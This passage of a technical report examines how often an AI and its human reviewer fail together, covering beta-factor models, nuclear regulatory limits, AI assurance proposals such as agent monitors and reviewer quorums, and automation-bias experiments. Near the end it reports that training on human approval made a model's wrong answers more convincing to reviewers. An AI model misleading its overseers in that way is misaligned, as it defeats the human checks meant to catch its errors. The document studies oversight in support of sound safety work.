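Checklist values may be low partly because the questions miss important causes. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) adds 33 questions from other published methods to the original 37. Most of the new questions concern people and programmable controllers. One is whether the operator has more than ten years' experience with the system, and another is whether the people who install and test it understand the consequences of common-cause failures.

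Because the IEC standard does not explain its scores, nobody can tell how many points a new question should carry. Govardhan Rao and colleagues therefore use a different formula, adapted from work on space launch vehicles. They sort the 70 questions into ten groups of defences. A group scores 1 if the system satisfies every question in it, 5 if it satisfies at least half, and 10 otherwise. The total, divided by its maximum of 100, then multiplies a ceiling that depends on the organisation's safety culture:

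β = (total score / 100) × ceiling.

The ceiling is 10 percent for a strong safety culture, 20 percent for a moderate one and 30 percent for a poor one. In their example, a set of pressure sensors scores 56, which gives a β of 5.6 percent in an organisation with a strong safety culture and 16.8 percent in one with a poor safety culture.

The formula can give values from 1 to 30 percent, a range that includes all of SINTEF's estimates. But the ceilings are judgements too, and the example system is fictitious. Govardhan Rao and colleagues answered the questions for one group of defences and assumed scores for the other nine. They plan to test the method on case studies from several industries. At present, the longer checklist is more useful for finding causes of joint failure than for estimating their probability.

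### A fixed limit on claims for redundancy

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits the joint failure probability itself. Under its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which inspectors use to judge safety cases, claims about common-cause failure should generally be no better than one failure per 100,000 demands. Four components that each fail once in 1,000 demands would all fail together once in a trillion demands if they were independent, but under the ONR principle their owner could claim only one in 100,000. For a complex or novel system, the claim may need to be weaker, such as one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. An owner who needs more reliability than this should provide at least two independent safety measures.

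The limit stays the same as the components improve, whereas a given β allows a lower claimed probability of joint failure. Under the beta-factor model, two components with p = 0.0005 and β = 0.01 fail together about once in 190,000 demands, but the owner could still claim no better than once in 100,000.

Many nuclear analysts also use one in 100,000 as the minimum joint probability for several operator errors. IEC 61508 does not allow a lower target for a single safety system that acts only on demand, even if the system contains redundant channels. This agreement is weak evidence that the number is right. ONR describes its figure as a judgement about the best claim that current data and methods could support for a simple system, and it would consider a strong case for a lower figure in exceptional circumstances.

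ONR may soon drop the number from its principles. Its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), still has a principle on common-cause failure but gives no figure. According to the draft, the possibility of common-cause failure limits a system's reliability however many redundant parts it has, and claims of high reliability are credible only with measures such as diversity and segregation. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) says that it wants shorter, higher-level principles and has separated them from detailed guidance, but it does not mention removing the figure. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR expects the final version in December (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

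Inspectors can still find the numbers in ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023). This guide defines the cut-off as the lowest chance of failure that anyone can claim for a single system, however diverse or redundant it is, and gives a typical range of one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Its next major review is due in October 2028. The limit could therefore survive as guidance, which would be easier to revise.

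If the chemical plant treated its AI and its engineer as one complex and novel system, it might use ONR's most cautious figure of one in 1,000. This is twice the product estimate of 0.0005 and happens to equal the joint failure probability in the example with hard and easy changes. But ONR chose the figure for engineered equipment, and it is unrelated to how often an engineer misses an AI's errors. If a better model made only one dangerous error in 2,000 changes, the figure would exceed the AI's own error rate.

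### Partners that fail at different rates

The beta-factor model assumes that both components have the same failure probability, so it does not fit an AI that errs on 1 percent of changes and an engineer who misses 5 percent of errors. If β is 5 percent, it is unclear whether shared causes account for 5 percent of the AI's errors or 5 percent of the engineer's misses. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method for the Analysis* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) notes the same difficulty for equipment, where the calculated probability of the same joint failure depends on which component the analyst starts from.

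An analyst could multiply β by the lower rate, by the higher one, or by something in between. Rausand and Lundteigen describe the use of the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two rates. For 0.01 and 0.05 it is about 0.022. Let s be β times the chosen rate, that is, the probability of a shared-cause failure. The joint failure probability is then approximately

s + (0.01 − s)(0.05 − s).

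| β | Applied to the lower rate | Applied to the geometric mean | Applied to the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00059 | 0.00071 | 0.00097 |
| 5% | 0.00097 | 0.0016 | 0.0029 |
| 20% | 0.0024 | 0.0047 | 0.01 |

At β = 5 percent, the highest result is three times the lowest. At 20 percent, SINTEF's value for fire dampers, applying β to the higher rate gives complete dependence, while applying it to the lower rate credits the engineer with stopping about three-quarters of the AI's errors. A safety case that cites β without naming the rate it multiplies therefore omits information that substantially affects the result.

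Rausand and Lundteigen warn that the geometric mean may give unrealistic results unless the rates are of the same order of magnitude. This could soon become a problem with AI, whose error rate may fall much faster than a person's miss rate. If the AI's error rate p were 0.0001 and the engineer's miss rate q stayed at 0.05, the geometric mean would be 0.0022. With β = 5 percent, the shared-cause term would be 0.00011, which is impossible because the AI and the engineer can't fail together more often than the AI fails.

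For human review, the clearest choice is to define β as a share of the AI's errors, because the conditional miss probability, c, also concerns those errors. With this definition, c is approximately β + (1 − β)q, the formula that nuclear analysts use. But in the example, where the AI has the lower error rate, this definition also gives the lowest answers in the table. An analyst who takes β = 1 percent from the IEC checklist would raise the plant's product estimate from 0.0005 to only 0.00059. The engineer already misses 5 percent of errors without any shared cause, so a minimum meant for highly reliable hardware makes little difference.

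### Software, and a person paired with an AI

In hardware, a shared cause is usually physical, such as corrosion, heat or a plugged pipe, and it disables both components. A software defect, by contrast, has no effect until a particular input activates it, and then every copy of the program that receives that input fails. Such failures are systematic, meaning they recur whenever the same conditions do.

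Shorthill and colleagues, some of them at Idaho National Laboratory, adapted the beta factor to software in nuclear plants. They had little failure data, so they modified Humphreys's checklist. They widened its range to between 0.1 and 99.9 percent and gave the most weight to how different the programs are and how similar their inputs are. Input similarity replaced physical separation, because moving a computer to another room does not change its software.

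The method was tested on the system that shuts a reactor down automatically. Eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions, compare sensor readings with set limits. For a failure of all eight, the checklist gave a β of 4.5 percent for the hardware and 42.9 percent for the software. Another 56.8 percent of a processor's software failures would also disable the other processor in its division, which receives the same readings. The remaining 0.3 percent of software failures are independent.

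Shorthill and colleagues report that this matches their assumption about identical programs. The match does not confirm the method, because they chose its weights and range with such systems in mind. If the eight processors ran completely different programs and the other scores stayed the same, β would still be 19 percent. For an average pair of the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the equivalent figure was about 1.7 percent, even though those programs received the same inputs. The method might overestimate β for different programs, or the programs in the experiment might have been unusually good.

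The original model fits a person and an AI less well than it fits two programs. Tangled code makes both the person and the AI more likely to fail, but it doesn't make either certain to fail. Analysts can still choose a β that gives the right joint failure probability, but that β would no longer be the share of failures that come from an identifiable shared cause.

Hardware checklists would also measure the wrong things. In the method of Govardhan Rao and colleagues, a question that does not apply counts as a "yes", so an AI and an engineer would get full marks on a question about separating power cables. A checklist for human review would need different questions. Instead of asking about physical separation, it could ask whether the engineer writes down what a change should do before she opens the AI's draft, and whether she has a source of information other than the specification the AI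 used. Instead of asking about different technologies, it could ask whether she tests the change on a simulator or only reads the code. It should also cover her workload, her practice with the AI's typical errors, and whether someone investigates the errors she misses. Two more questions have no hardware equivalent: whether the AI's developers trained it to win human approval, and whether the model has changed since the last assessment.

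These questions could guide improvements now, but turning the answers into a value of β requires data on how often people and AI systems fail together. No field data comparable to SINTEF's appear to exist for such pairs. Under ONR's draft principles, safety case owners who use AI to generate parts of a case should apply "appropriate oversight", but the draft also gives no figure for how much that oversight reduces the risk.

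Such data would also be harder to collect than SINTEF's. The next test will usually reveal an unnoticed valve failure. But if the AI makes an error and the engineer misses it, the change goes into service with a record showing that it passed review.

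## AI assurance proposals: worst-case bounds or multiplied error rates

In 2026, several researchers published methods for arguing that an AI system is safe. They differ in how they handle not knowing how often two safeguards fail together. Some assume the worst case, some multiply the error rates, and others measure the dependence and accept a weaker guarantee where data are missing. These methods are research proposals, and no standard or regulator backs them.

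### Assuming the worst

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out a procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, defined to include the model's tools, permissions and safeguards. If two safeguards fail with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the analyst must report the Fréchet bounds on the probability that both fail, which are 0 and 0.1. Multiplying the two probabilities would give 0.02, a fifth of the worst case. Analysts may multiply only if they can show that the safeguards are independent, for example because they have separate code, data, vendors and causes of failure.

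The rule applies to safeguards that act after the AI has failed. The AI's own failure enters through a different formula:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm.

If every missed error causes harm, the middle factor is the conditional miss probability, c. Srivastava requires tests on actual failures to estimate it. Suppose such tests at the chemical plant show that the engineer misses at most 20 percent of the AI's errors and an automatic checker misses at most 10 percent. In the worst case, they both miss the same 10 percent, and the joint failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Multiplying the two miss rates together would instead give 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0002.

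Under R-BED, a human reviewer gets credit only after someone plants errors in the material being reviewed, at a realistic workload, and measures how many the reviewer catches. The tester also records how often the reviewer approves recommendations known to be wrong, how often they reject correct ones, and how long each review takes. Very quick reviews that approve nearly everything suggest rubber-stamping. The reviewer must be able to block or reverse the action. Where the possible harm is severe, someone outside the team that builds or runs the system must take part in the measuring.

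Planted errors measure q, so a good score on them does not establish c. The test with wrong recommendations could establish c if the AI had made those recommendations itself, but Srivastava does not specify where they come from. An owner could therefore follow the procedure and still have no evidence about the errors the AI actually makes.

The statistical requirements are also strict. The analyst sets an acceptable miss rate before the test, and the upper confidence limit must not exceed it. If the engineer misses five of 100 planted errors, the upper limit is about 11 percent, so a claim that she misses at most 10 percent remains "unresolved", and R-BED does not treat unresolved claims as safe. She could support the claim by catching 29 out of 29, but someone whose true miss rate is 5 percent would catch all 29 less than a quarter of the time.

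Srivastava also compares results with and without a safeguard. In his invented example, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without the safeguard and one of 80 with it. The ratio of these rates suggests that the safeguard lets through about 4 percent of the harm. Srivastava instead divides the upper confidence limit for the rate with the safeguard by the lower limit for the rate without it, which gives 41 percent. This tenfold increase comes entirely from the small samples, before any assumption about dependence.

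Srivastava states that nobody has empirically validated R-BED. He lists seven untested hypotheses about whether it works, and his worked example uses invented data. The Fréchet bounds are mathematical results and need no empirical test, but it is an open question whether the procedure around them leads to better decisions.

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describe a monitor that applies a worst-case rule to each of an AI agent's actions before it takes effect. In their example, an agent wants to send an outside service some text based on two messages. A classifier gives one message a 0.45 probability of containing confidential information and the other a 0.25 probability. The probability that at least one message is confidential is 0.59 if the two are independent and could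 be as high as 0.70 if they are not, so a monitor that considers them together would block the action at a threshold of 0.5. A monitor that compares each message's probability with that threshold separately would allow it.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues' method allows for every possible correlation unless the engineer knows something more specific, such as that two tools fail independently. An exact calculation would take too long for real-time use, so they use a faster approximation that can overstate the risk but never understate it. The monitor therefore blocks some safe actions. The method does not model a human reviewer. It is for software checks whose failure rates engineers can measure, and it assumes that attackers can't change those rates.

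### What the worst case costs

How much a worst-case assumption raises the estimated failure rate depends on how the safeguards are arranged. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that visits residents in a care home. One layer of software checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's policies. A second checks that the robot is certified to act in its surroundings, and a third controls its movements. The robot is safe only if all three layers work, because each checks something that the others cannot.

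The paper assigns the layers illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. In the worst case, the failures never coincide, and the probability that all three layers work is 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.770. Multiplying the three probabilities, which assumes independence, gives 0.787. The difference is small because the worst case adds the three failure probabilities, and independence removes only their small overlaps.

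Now suppose three layers with the same failure rates guard against the same hazard, and any one of them is enough to stop it.

| Arrangement | Probability of system failure, product | Probability of system failure, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers must work | 0.213 | 0.230 |
| Any one layer is enough | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

The worst case is 8 percent higher than the product in the first arrangement and 125 times higher in the second. Human review of AI output belongs to the second, since harm requires both the AI and the reviewer to fail. So even if assuming the worst case raises the failure estimate only slightly for an architecture like the robot's, it may raise it much more for human review.

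Bensalem and colleagues also try to improve the worst-case figure of 0.770 with data on pairs of layers. If each pair fails together 2 percent of the time, they add 0.02 for each of the three pairs and present the result, 0.830, as a lower bound. But their exact calculation from the same inputs gives 0.826, so 0.830 is too high to be a lower bound. Adding all three pairs overcorrects for cases where every layer fails at once. Adding only two gives 0.810, which is a valid lower bound.

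The same distinction matters for the sub-claims of a safety case, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats as independent. If all the claims have to be true and they tend to be true or false together, multiplying understates the overall confidence, which is a conservative error. The worst-case bound is only slightly lower than the product when every claim is nearly certain. Ten claims held with 99 percent confidence give 90.4 percent by multiplication and 90 percent in the worst case, but ten claims at 90 percent give 35 percent by multiplication and zero in the worst case.

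A safety case may also offer two separate arguments for one claim, so that the second still supports it if the first is wrong. If each argument has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, multiplying gives a 1 percent chance that both are wrong. But the chance could be as high as 10 percent, because one mistaken assumption could make both arguments wrong. Assuming independence throughout a safety case can therefore be cautious in one part and optimistic in another.

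### Multiplying the miss rates

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues for multiplying error rates. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. The test's developers had concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70 percent accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that this judges the AI as if it worked alone. If a researcher misses 20 percent of hazards and an AI assistant misses 30 percent, he calculates that 6 percent of hazards (20% × 30%) will escape both.

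The table shows his three examples, with the Fréchet maximum added.

| Example | Person misses | AI misses | Both miss, product | Both miss, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions, weak AI | 20% | 40% | 8% | 20% |
| Ordinary conditions, average AI | 20% | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Tired person on a night shift, average AI | 50% | 30% | 15% | 30% |

Radpour justifies multiplying the human and AI error rates by arguing that people and AI models make different kinds of error. People get tired, concentrate on one task and overlook others, and become used to small departures from the rules. A language model has none of these weaknesses, which is a good reason to expect that a person's lapse at the end of a long shift will not coincide with a lapse by the AI.

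But a person and an AI can miss the same hazards for different reasons. Suppose one hazard in four is obscure, and the person misses 50 percent of the obscure ones and the AI 60 percent. Of the rest, the person misses 10 percent and the AI 20 percent. Their overall miss rates are still 20 and 30 percent. But if their misses are independent within each group, 9 percent of hazards are missed by both, compared with Radpour's 6 percent.

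Radpour warns that errors are most dangerous when they become correlated, for instance because people "defer uncritically to incorrect AI outputs". But he expects the errors of an AI in an advisory or auditing role to be largely uncorrelated with lapses of human attention. He gives no measurement of that correlation, and his 6 percent figure makes no allowance for such deference.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much deference matters. If the person relies entirely on the AI for a share d of the hazards and checks the others independently, the share that goes unnoticed is

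0.30 × d + 0.06 × (1 − d).

When d is 25 percent, 12 percent of hazards go unnoticed, twice Radpour's figure. Above about 58 percent, the person would do better without the AI. With complete deference, 30 percent of hazards go unnoticed. This exceeds the table's worst case of 20 percent because someone who has stopped looking misses far more than 20 percent of hazards.

People can also ignore an AI's correct warnings, and Radpour accepts that the benefit depends on their willingness to act on them. If the researcher acts on only half of the correct warnings about hazards she has missed, 13 percent of hazards get through.

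Radpour cites clinical research in which AI decision support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent. More than half of the errors remained, whereas an AI with a 30 percent miss rate, independent of the clinicians' errors, would have left 30 percent of them. The comparison is only suggestive, because Radpour does not give the AI's accuracy on its own. The result supports his view that an imperfect AI can be useful, but it does not show that multiplying error rates predicts how much the AI helps.

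In Radpour's case, the AI also checks a person's work, instead of a person checking the AI's. A researcher can finish looking for hazards before she sees the AI's list, so its omissions need not affect her, whereas an engineer reviewing a draft sees the AI's answer from the start. Radpour also regards an AI auditor's active mistakes mainly as false alarms, which are a nuisance, but in the plant's software such mistakes are the hazard. The 6 percent figure would therefore not be evidence about the plant even if it were right for the laboratory.

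### One fault and several reviewers

An owner who doubts one reviewer might add more. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) examines groups of reviewers who vote on risky actions, such as shutting down a copy of a database. Suppose an action needs approval from three of five reviewers, and three of the five rely on the same data feed. If the feed is out of date, all three can wrongly approve the action, which is enough for it to go ahead.

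He and Yu measure a group's resilience by the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. In this example the number is one. They prove that adding reviewers cannot increase resilience if the number of approvals required stays the same. Using AI models from different developers does not help either if all the models read the same faulty data. The result also depends on how far back the analyst traces the reviewers' information. Two reviewers who use separate interfaces seem to be exposed to separate faults if the analyst does not check whether both interfaces draw on one database.

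This number is not a probability, because a fault can reach a reviewer without misleading them. To see how large the effect could be, suppose each of the five reviewers independently approves 10 percent of bad actions. A majority then approves 0.9 percent of them. Suppose also that 5 percent of the time, a fault in a source they all share raises each reviewer's chance of approving a bad action to 90 percent. While the fault is present, a majority approves 99 percent of bad actions. Averaged over all bad actions, the rate rises to 5.8 percent, and the shared fault accounts for most of it.

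He and Yu's definition of a reviewer includes people, but their paper is mainly about AI agents. They tested their model with calculations and computer simulations in which they programmed the faults. Simulations cannot show how often a real reviewer, human or AI, would accept faulty data. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for testing actual models.

The proofs apply to the plant. If three engineers all check the AI's code against the same faulty specification, adding a fourth who uses the same specification would not make the group more resilient. The owner would do better to give one of the three a different source to check against.

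### Measuring the dependence

The remaining option is to collect data on joint failures. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) did this for pairs of AI agents. Each agent had to follow a list of rules, called a behavioural contract, and ordinary code, not an AI judge, checked whether it did. In 6,000 tasks with two copies of the same model, the first agent failed 39.4 percent of the time and the second 37.2 percent. If these failures had been independent, both agents would have failed in 14.6 percent of tasks, but both failed in 36.3 percent. Both failed in 90 percent of the tasks where at least one did.

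The published counts also show that the second agent failed 92 percent of the tasks that the first had failed. The figure was still 87 percent when the second agent was a model from another company. The second agent worked from the first one's output, which may explain part of this overlap, but agents that worked separately on the same tasks also failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. These models failed more than a third of the time, and no people took part, so the percentages are weak evidence about an engineer who reviews a much more reliable AI.

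Bhardwaj and colleagues use such data to certify a minimum success rate for a whole system, and the strength of the guarantee depends on the measurements available. If the data include the whole system's successes and failures with all the agents running together, the guarantee is an ordinary lower confidence limit on that success rate. Otherwise, the method uses how often individual agents succeed and how often pairs or larger groups succeed on the same tasks. A computer searches every form of dependence consistent with those rates, allowing for sampling error, and reports the lowest system success rate.

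The weaker guarantee is the default. To get the stronger one, users have to state explicitly that the whole system ran and that they observed the outcome. Users who forget to do so get the weaker guarantee, which is still valid. But if they make the statement and it is false, the guarantee is unsound, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

In one test, four agents all succeeded on 53.3 percent of 717 tasks. Using the success rates of individual agents and pairs, Bhardwaj and colleagues could certify only that all four succeeded on at least 24.6 percent. Adding data on groups of three raised this lower bound to 41.2 percent. Even the default method, which uses individual and pair rates, requires agents to have worked on the same tasks. With only individual success rates, the calculation reduces to the Fréchet bounds.

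With one AI and one reviewer, the rate at which the pair fails together is the joint failure probability, so there is no intermediate option between using the Fréchet bounds and measuring that probability directly. Pairwise failure rates could help a plant with an AI, two engineers and an automatic checker. If the owner knew how often each pair failed together, the probability that all four fail together could be no higher than the lowest of those rates.

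Another approach is to assume a mathematical form for the dependence and fit it to the data, but Bhardwaj and colleagues show that this can give wrong answers. They simulated three agents that all succeeded together 33.0 percent of the time, while a standard model fitted to the individual and pair rates predicted 39.2 percent. A lower limit that should have been valid in 95 percent of simulations was valid in 36 percent with 250 tasks and in 1 percent with 2,000, because more data reduced the estimated uncertainty without correcting the error. An owner takes the same risk by fitting a single degree of dependence to pairs of reviewers and using it to predict how often all the reviewers fail together.

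Ghanem directly addresses the case of a reviewer checking an AI's work. Like Radpour, he expects people and AI models to have different weaknesses, but he proposes measuring a person's independence. A tester measures Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, c/q, using items with the AI's own flaws, items with independently planted flaws and comparable items with no flaws. The ratio is 1 if the reviewer misses both kinds of flaw equally often.

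Ghanem recommends a separate ratio, with a confidence interval, for each type of flaw. Suppose, for example, that the engineer misses 2 percent of unit errors and 32 percent of silent failures, whether they come from the AI or from a tester. If nine-tenths of the planted flaws are unit errors and the rest are silent failures, q is 0.05. If the AI's flaws are half unit errors and half silent failures, c is 0.17. The overall ratio is 3.4, yet the ratio for each type is 1, because the engineer is no worse at catching the AI's version of either flaw. The overall ratio is high because the test contained too few silent failures, and planting more would correct it. A ratio above 1 within one type would point to a different problem, such as drafts in which the flaw looks reasonable.

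A safety case needs c itself as well as the ratio, because a reviewer with a good ratio can still miss many of the AI's errors. A reviewer who misses half of the planted flaws and half of the AI's errors has a ratio of 1. One who misses 2 percent of planted flaws and 10 percent of the AI's errors has a ratio of 5 but lets through only a fifth as many of the AI's errors. Ghanem leaves it to whoever is accountable for the system to decide what ratio is acceptable. The ratio is most useful for finding out why c is higher than the planted errors suggested.

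Ghanem predicts that the ratio will be higher when the owner lets reviewers see the AI's verdict before they record their own. He would abandon the prediction if the order made no measurable difference. He reports no experiment of his own and cites earlier studies of people working with AI as indirect support.

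## Experiments on reviewers shown wrong AI output

Researchers have run many experiments, mostly in medicine, in which people see wrong AI output. The most useful ones for a safety case compare how often people get the same cases wrong without AI and when shown the AI's wrong answer. The error rate with the wrong answer shown is the conditional miss probability, c. The error rate without AI can stand in for q, although it comes from people solving cases by themselves rather than looking for planted errors.

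The formula that nuclear analysts use then gives the degree of dependence:

a = (c − q) / (1 − q).

Suppose people get 20 percent of cases wrong unaided (q = 0.20) and 55 percent wrong when the AI is wrong (c = 0.55). Then a = 0.35/0.80 = 0.44. Of every 100 people, 80 would be right alone, but only 45 are right after seeing the AI's wrong answer. The net loss is 35 right answers, and a is that loss as a share of the 80. If a study reports only some of the rates, the formula still limits a to between c − q, the rise in the miss rate, and c.

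### Doctors reading images

In the 2000s, Alberdi, Povyakalo, Strigini and colleagues studied people who read mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. When the software failed to mark a cancer, these readers were more likely to miss it than readers without the software. They had apparently come to treat a missing mark as a sign that nothing was there.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested wrong advice instead of missing advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes their experiment, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong, which gives a = 0.75. Very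 experienced readers graded 82.3 and 45.5 percent correctly, which gives a = 0.45. Both values are probably too high, because the radiologists would have done less well with no suggestion than with a correct one. If the inexperienced readers would have graded 60 percent correctly on their own, for example, their a would be 0.67.

Later experiments also measured unaided performance. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of children's eardrums, for 30 seconds each. Participants chose between a normal eardrum, an acute infection and fluid behind the eardrum. They then saw the same images again with probabilities that the researchers had invented and presented as AI output. For three images, the researchers gave a wrong diagnosis the highest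 probability. On those three, the miss rate rose from 59 to 75 percent, so a = 0.40. The value of a was 0.51 for the students and 0.36 for doctors with at least 11 years of experience.

The three images were also harder than the other 18. Before seeing any AI advice, participants got the three wrong 59 percent of the time and the others 33 percent of the time. An analyst who knew only the overall unaided miss rate of 36 percent would calculate a = 0.61. The lower figure of 0.40 reflects only the effect of seeing the wrong answer, and the difference between the two figures comes from the difficulty of the images.

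Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used real errors made by commercial software. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. The software had raised false alarms on ten of the scans. The three least experienced radiologists rated these spots as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in seven with them. If any other rating counts as an error, a was 0.63 for this group, 0.22 for the three moderately experienced radiologists and zero for the three very experienced ones.

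This is a strict definition of an error, since a doubtful rating does not necessarily harm the patient. But the least experienced radiologists also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these spots instead of nine. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a marked spot even if they did not believe the mark was correct, so a reviewer can pass on an AI error without being deceived by it.

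Readers sometimes follow most of an AI's errors. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, they also missed 70 percent of the abnormalities that the AI missed and accepted 76 percent of its false alarms. These figures are approximate because some of the published percentages do not add up. They give c but not a, because there is no unaided miss rate for the same cases.

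### Doctors with advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others.

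The 76.1 percent includes the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the misled group was right in about 62 percent of the other three, and *a* was about 0.32. The comparison group had error-free AI advice, so *a* would be lower against unaided physicians. On the other hand, participants could choose whether to consult the AI, while an engineer who reviews an AI's draft has no such choice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of the participants consulted it, and the rest could hardly have been misled.

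An older randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did include unaided clinicians. McKnight's Senior Living reports that clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time without AI, and that their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. This gives a = 0.15, or more if some of the biased predictions were right. When the AI also explained its predictions, accuracy fell by 9.1 points instead.

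In these experiments the researchers decided where the AI would fail. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a language model's own errors. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After each question, they saw the AI's answer with the medical texts it cited, judged whether the texts supported that answer, and could then change their own.

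In the published counts, the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. On those 92, the physicians were wrong 44 times before they saw the AI's answer and 61 times afterwards, so c = 0.66 and a = 0.35. When the AI was right, the physicians had been wrong only 27 percent of the time on their own, so the AI tended to fail on questions that people also found hard. If the two had failed independently, both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions. Shared difficulty raised this to 44, and seeing the wrong answer raised it to 61, so each effect added about 17 decisions. Testing the physicians alone would not have revealed either effect.

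The physicians gave up a right answer more often when they thought that the citations supported the AI's wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought that none of the cited texts supported the AI's answer (a = 0.08), but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did (a = 0.65). Physicians who were already half persuaded may have judged the citations more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Chanda and colleagues still suspect that citing a source that is on topic but does not establish the answer may be more dangerous than citing no source.

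The format of the advice may also matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases, most of them with help from GPT-4, and left the model's errors in place. The radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis 25 to 31 percent of the time when the model gave a single diagnosis without reasoning, and 30 percent of the time when it gave step-by-step reasoning. When it listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, they adopted a wrong first choice 63 to 80 percent of the time.

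These percentages are lower limits on c, because a radiologist can also reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one. The model did not make the same errors in every format, so some of the difference between formats may come from the cases.

### Code and text

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to the case of the chemical plant's engineer. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it is not. Eighty-six programmers judged whether assertions that language models had written for short Python functions were correct. They recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, so c = 0.51. They were about equally confident in both cases.

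One faulty assertion concerned a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The assertion was meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers, so it would reject a correct result for a list that contains the same number twice. This kind of misplaced condition could stop a shutdown from triggering. Adding an explanation in plain English did not help the programmers overall. Poor explanations made them less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than no explanation did.

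The experiment had no group that worked without AI output, so a is unknown, but it cannot exceed 0.51. The functions were short exercises, and the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Current models would presumably make fewer such errors, which would lower p but not necessarily c.

An AI can also lead a programmer to overlook a fault by drawing attention elsewhere. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers looked for faults that researchers had planted in code. Those who started from an automatic review concentrated on the lines it mentioned, and ChatGPT's review did not help them find more of the serious faults than they found on their own. If the AI's review leaves out a serious fault, the developer may not check the lines that contain it, much as mammogram readers missed cancers that the software had not marked.

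Checking text gives similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. Even with the most helpful form of support, they corrected only 47.5 percent of its wrong answers, so c was about 0.53. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a source document. Using a search tool to find the relevant passages was faster than reading the whole document and about as accurate. Using an explanation from a language model was also faster, but people relied on it too much and were less accurate.

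*EduPanel* (2026) shows that c depends on whose judgement takes effect. Experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and objected to 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of four-point errors but 29 percent of two-point errors. If the AI's rating stands unless an expert objects, 56 percent of the planted errors get through. An engineer who approves or rejects a draft is in this position. If the expert's own rating counts instead, the AI's errors do much less harm, because the experts rarely changed their ratings after seeing the AI's.

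Training on human approval can make errors harder to catch even if reviewers are no more deferential. In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, such training raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task. If q is the miss rate before the training, a was at least 0.24 for reading and 0.18 for programming. The reading result is doubtful because of the shortened passages Chandna and colleagues found. They did not repeat the human part of the study, so the evidence for the effect on reviewers still comes from the original experiment.

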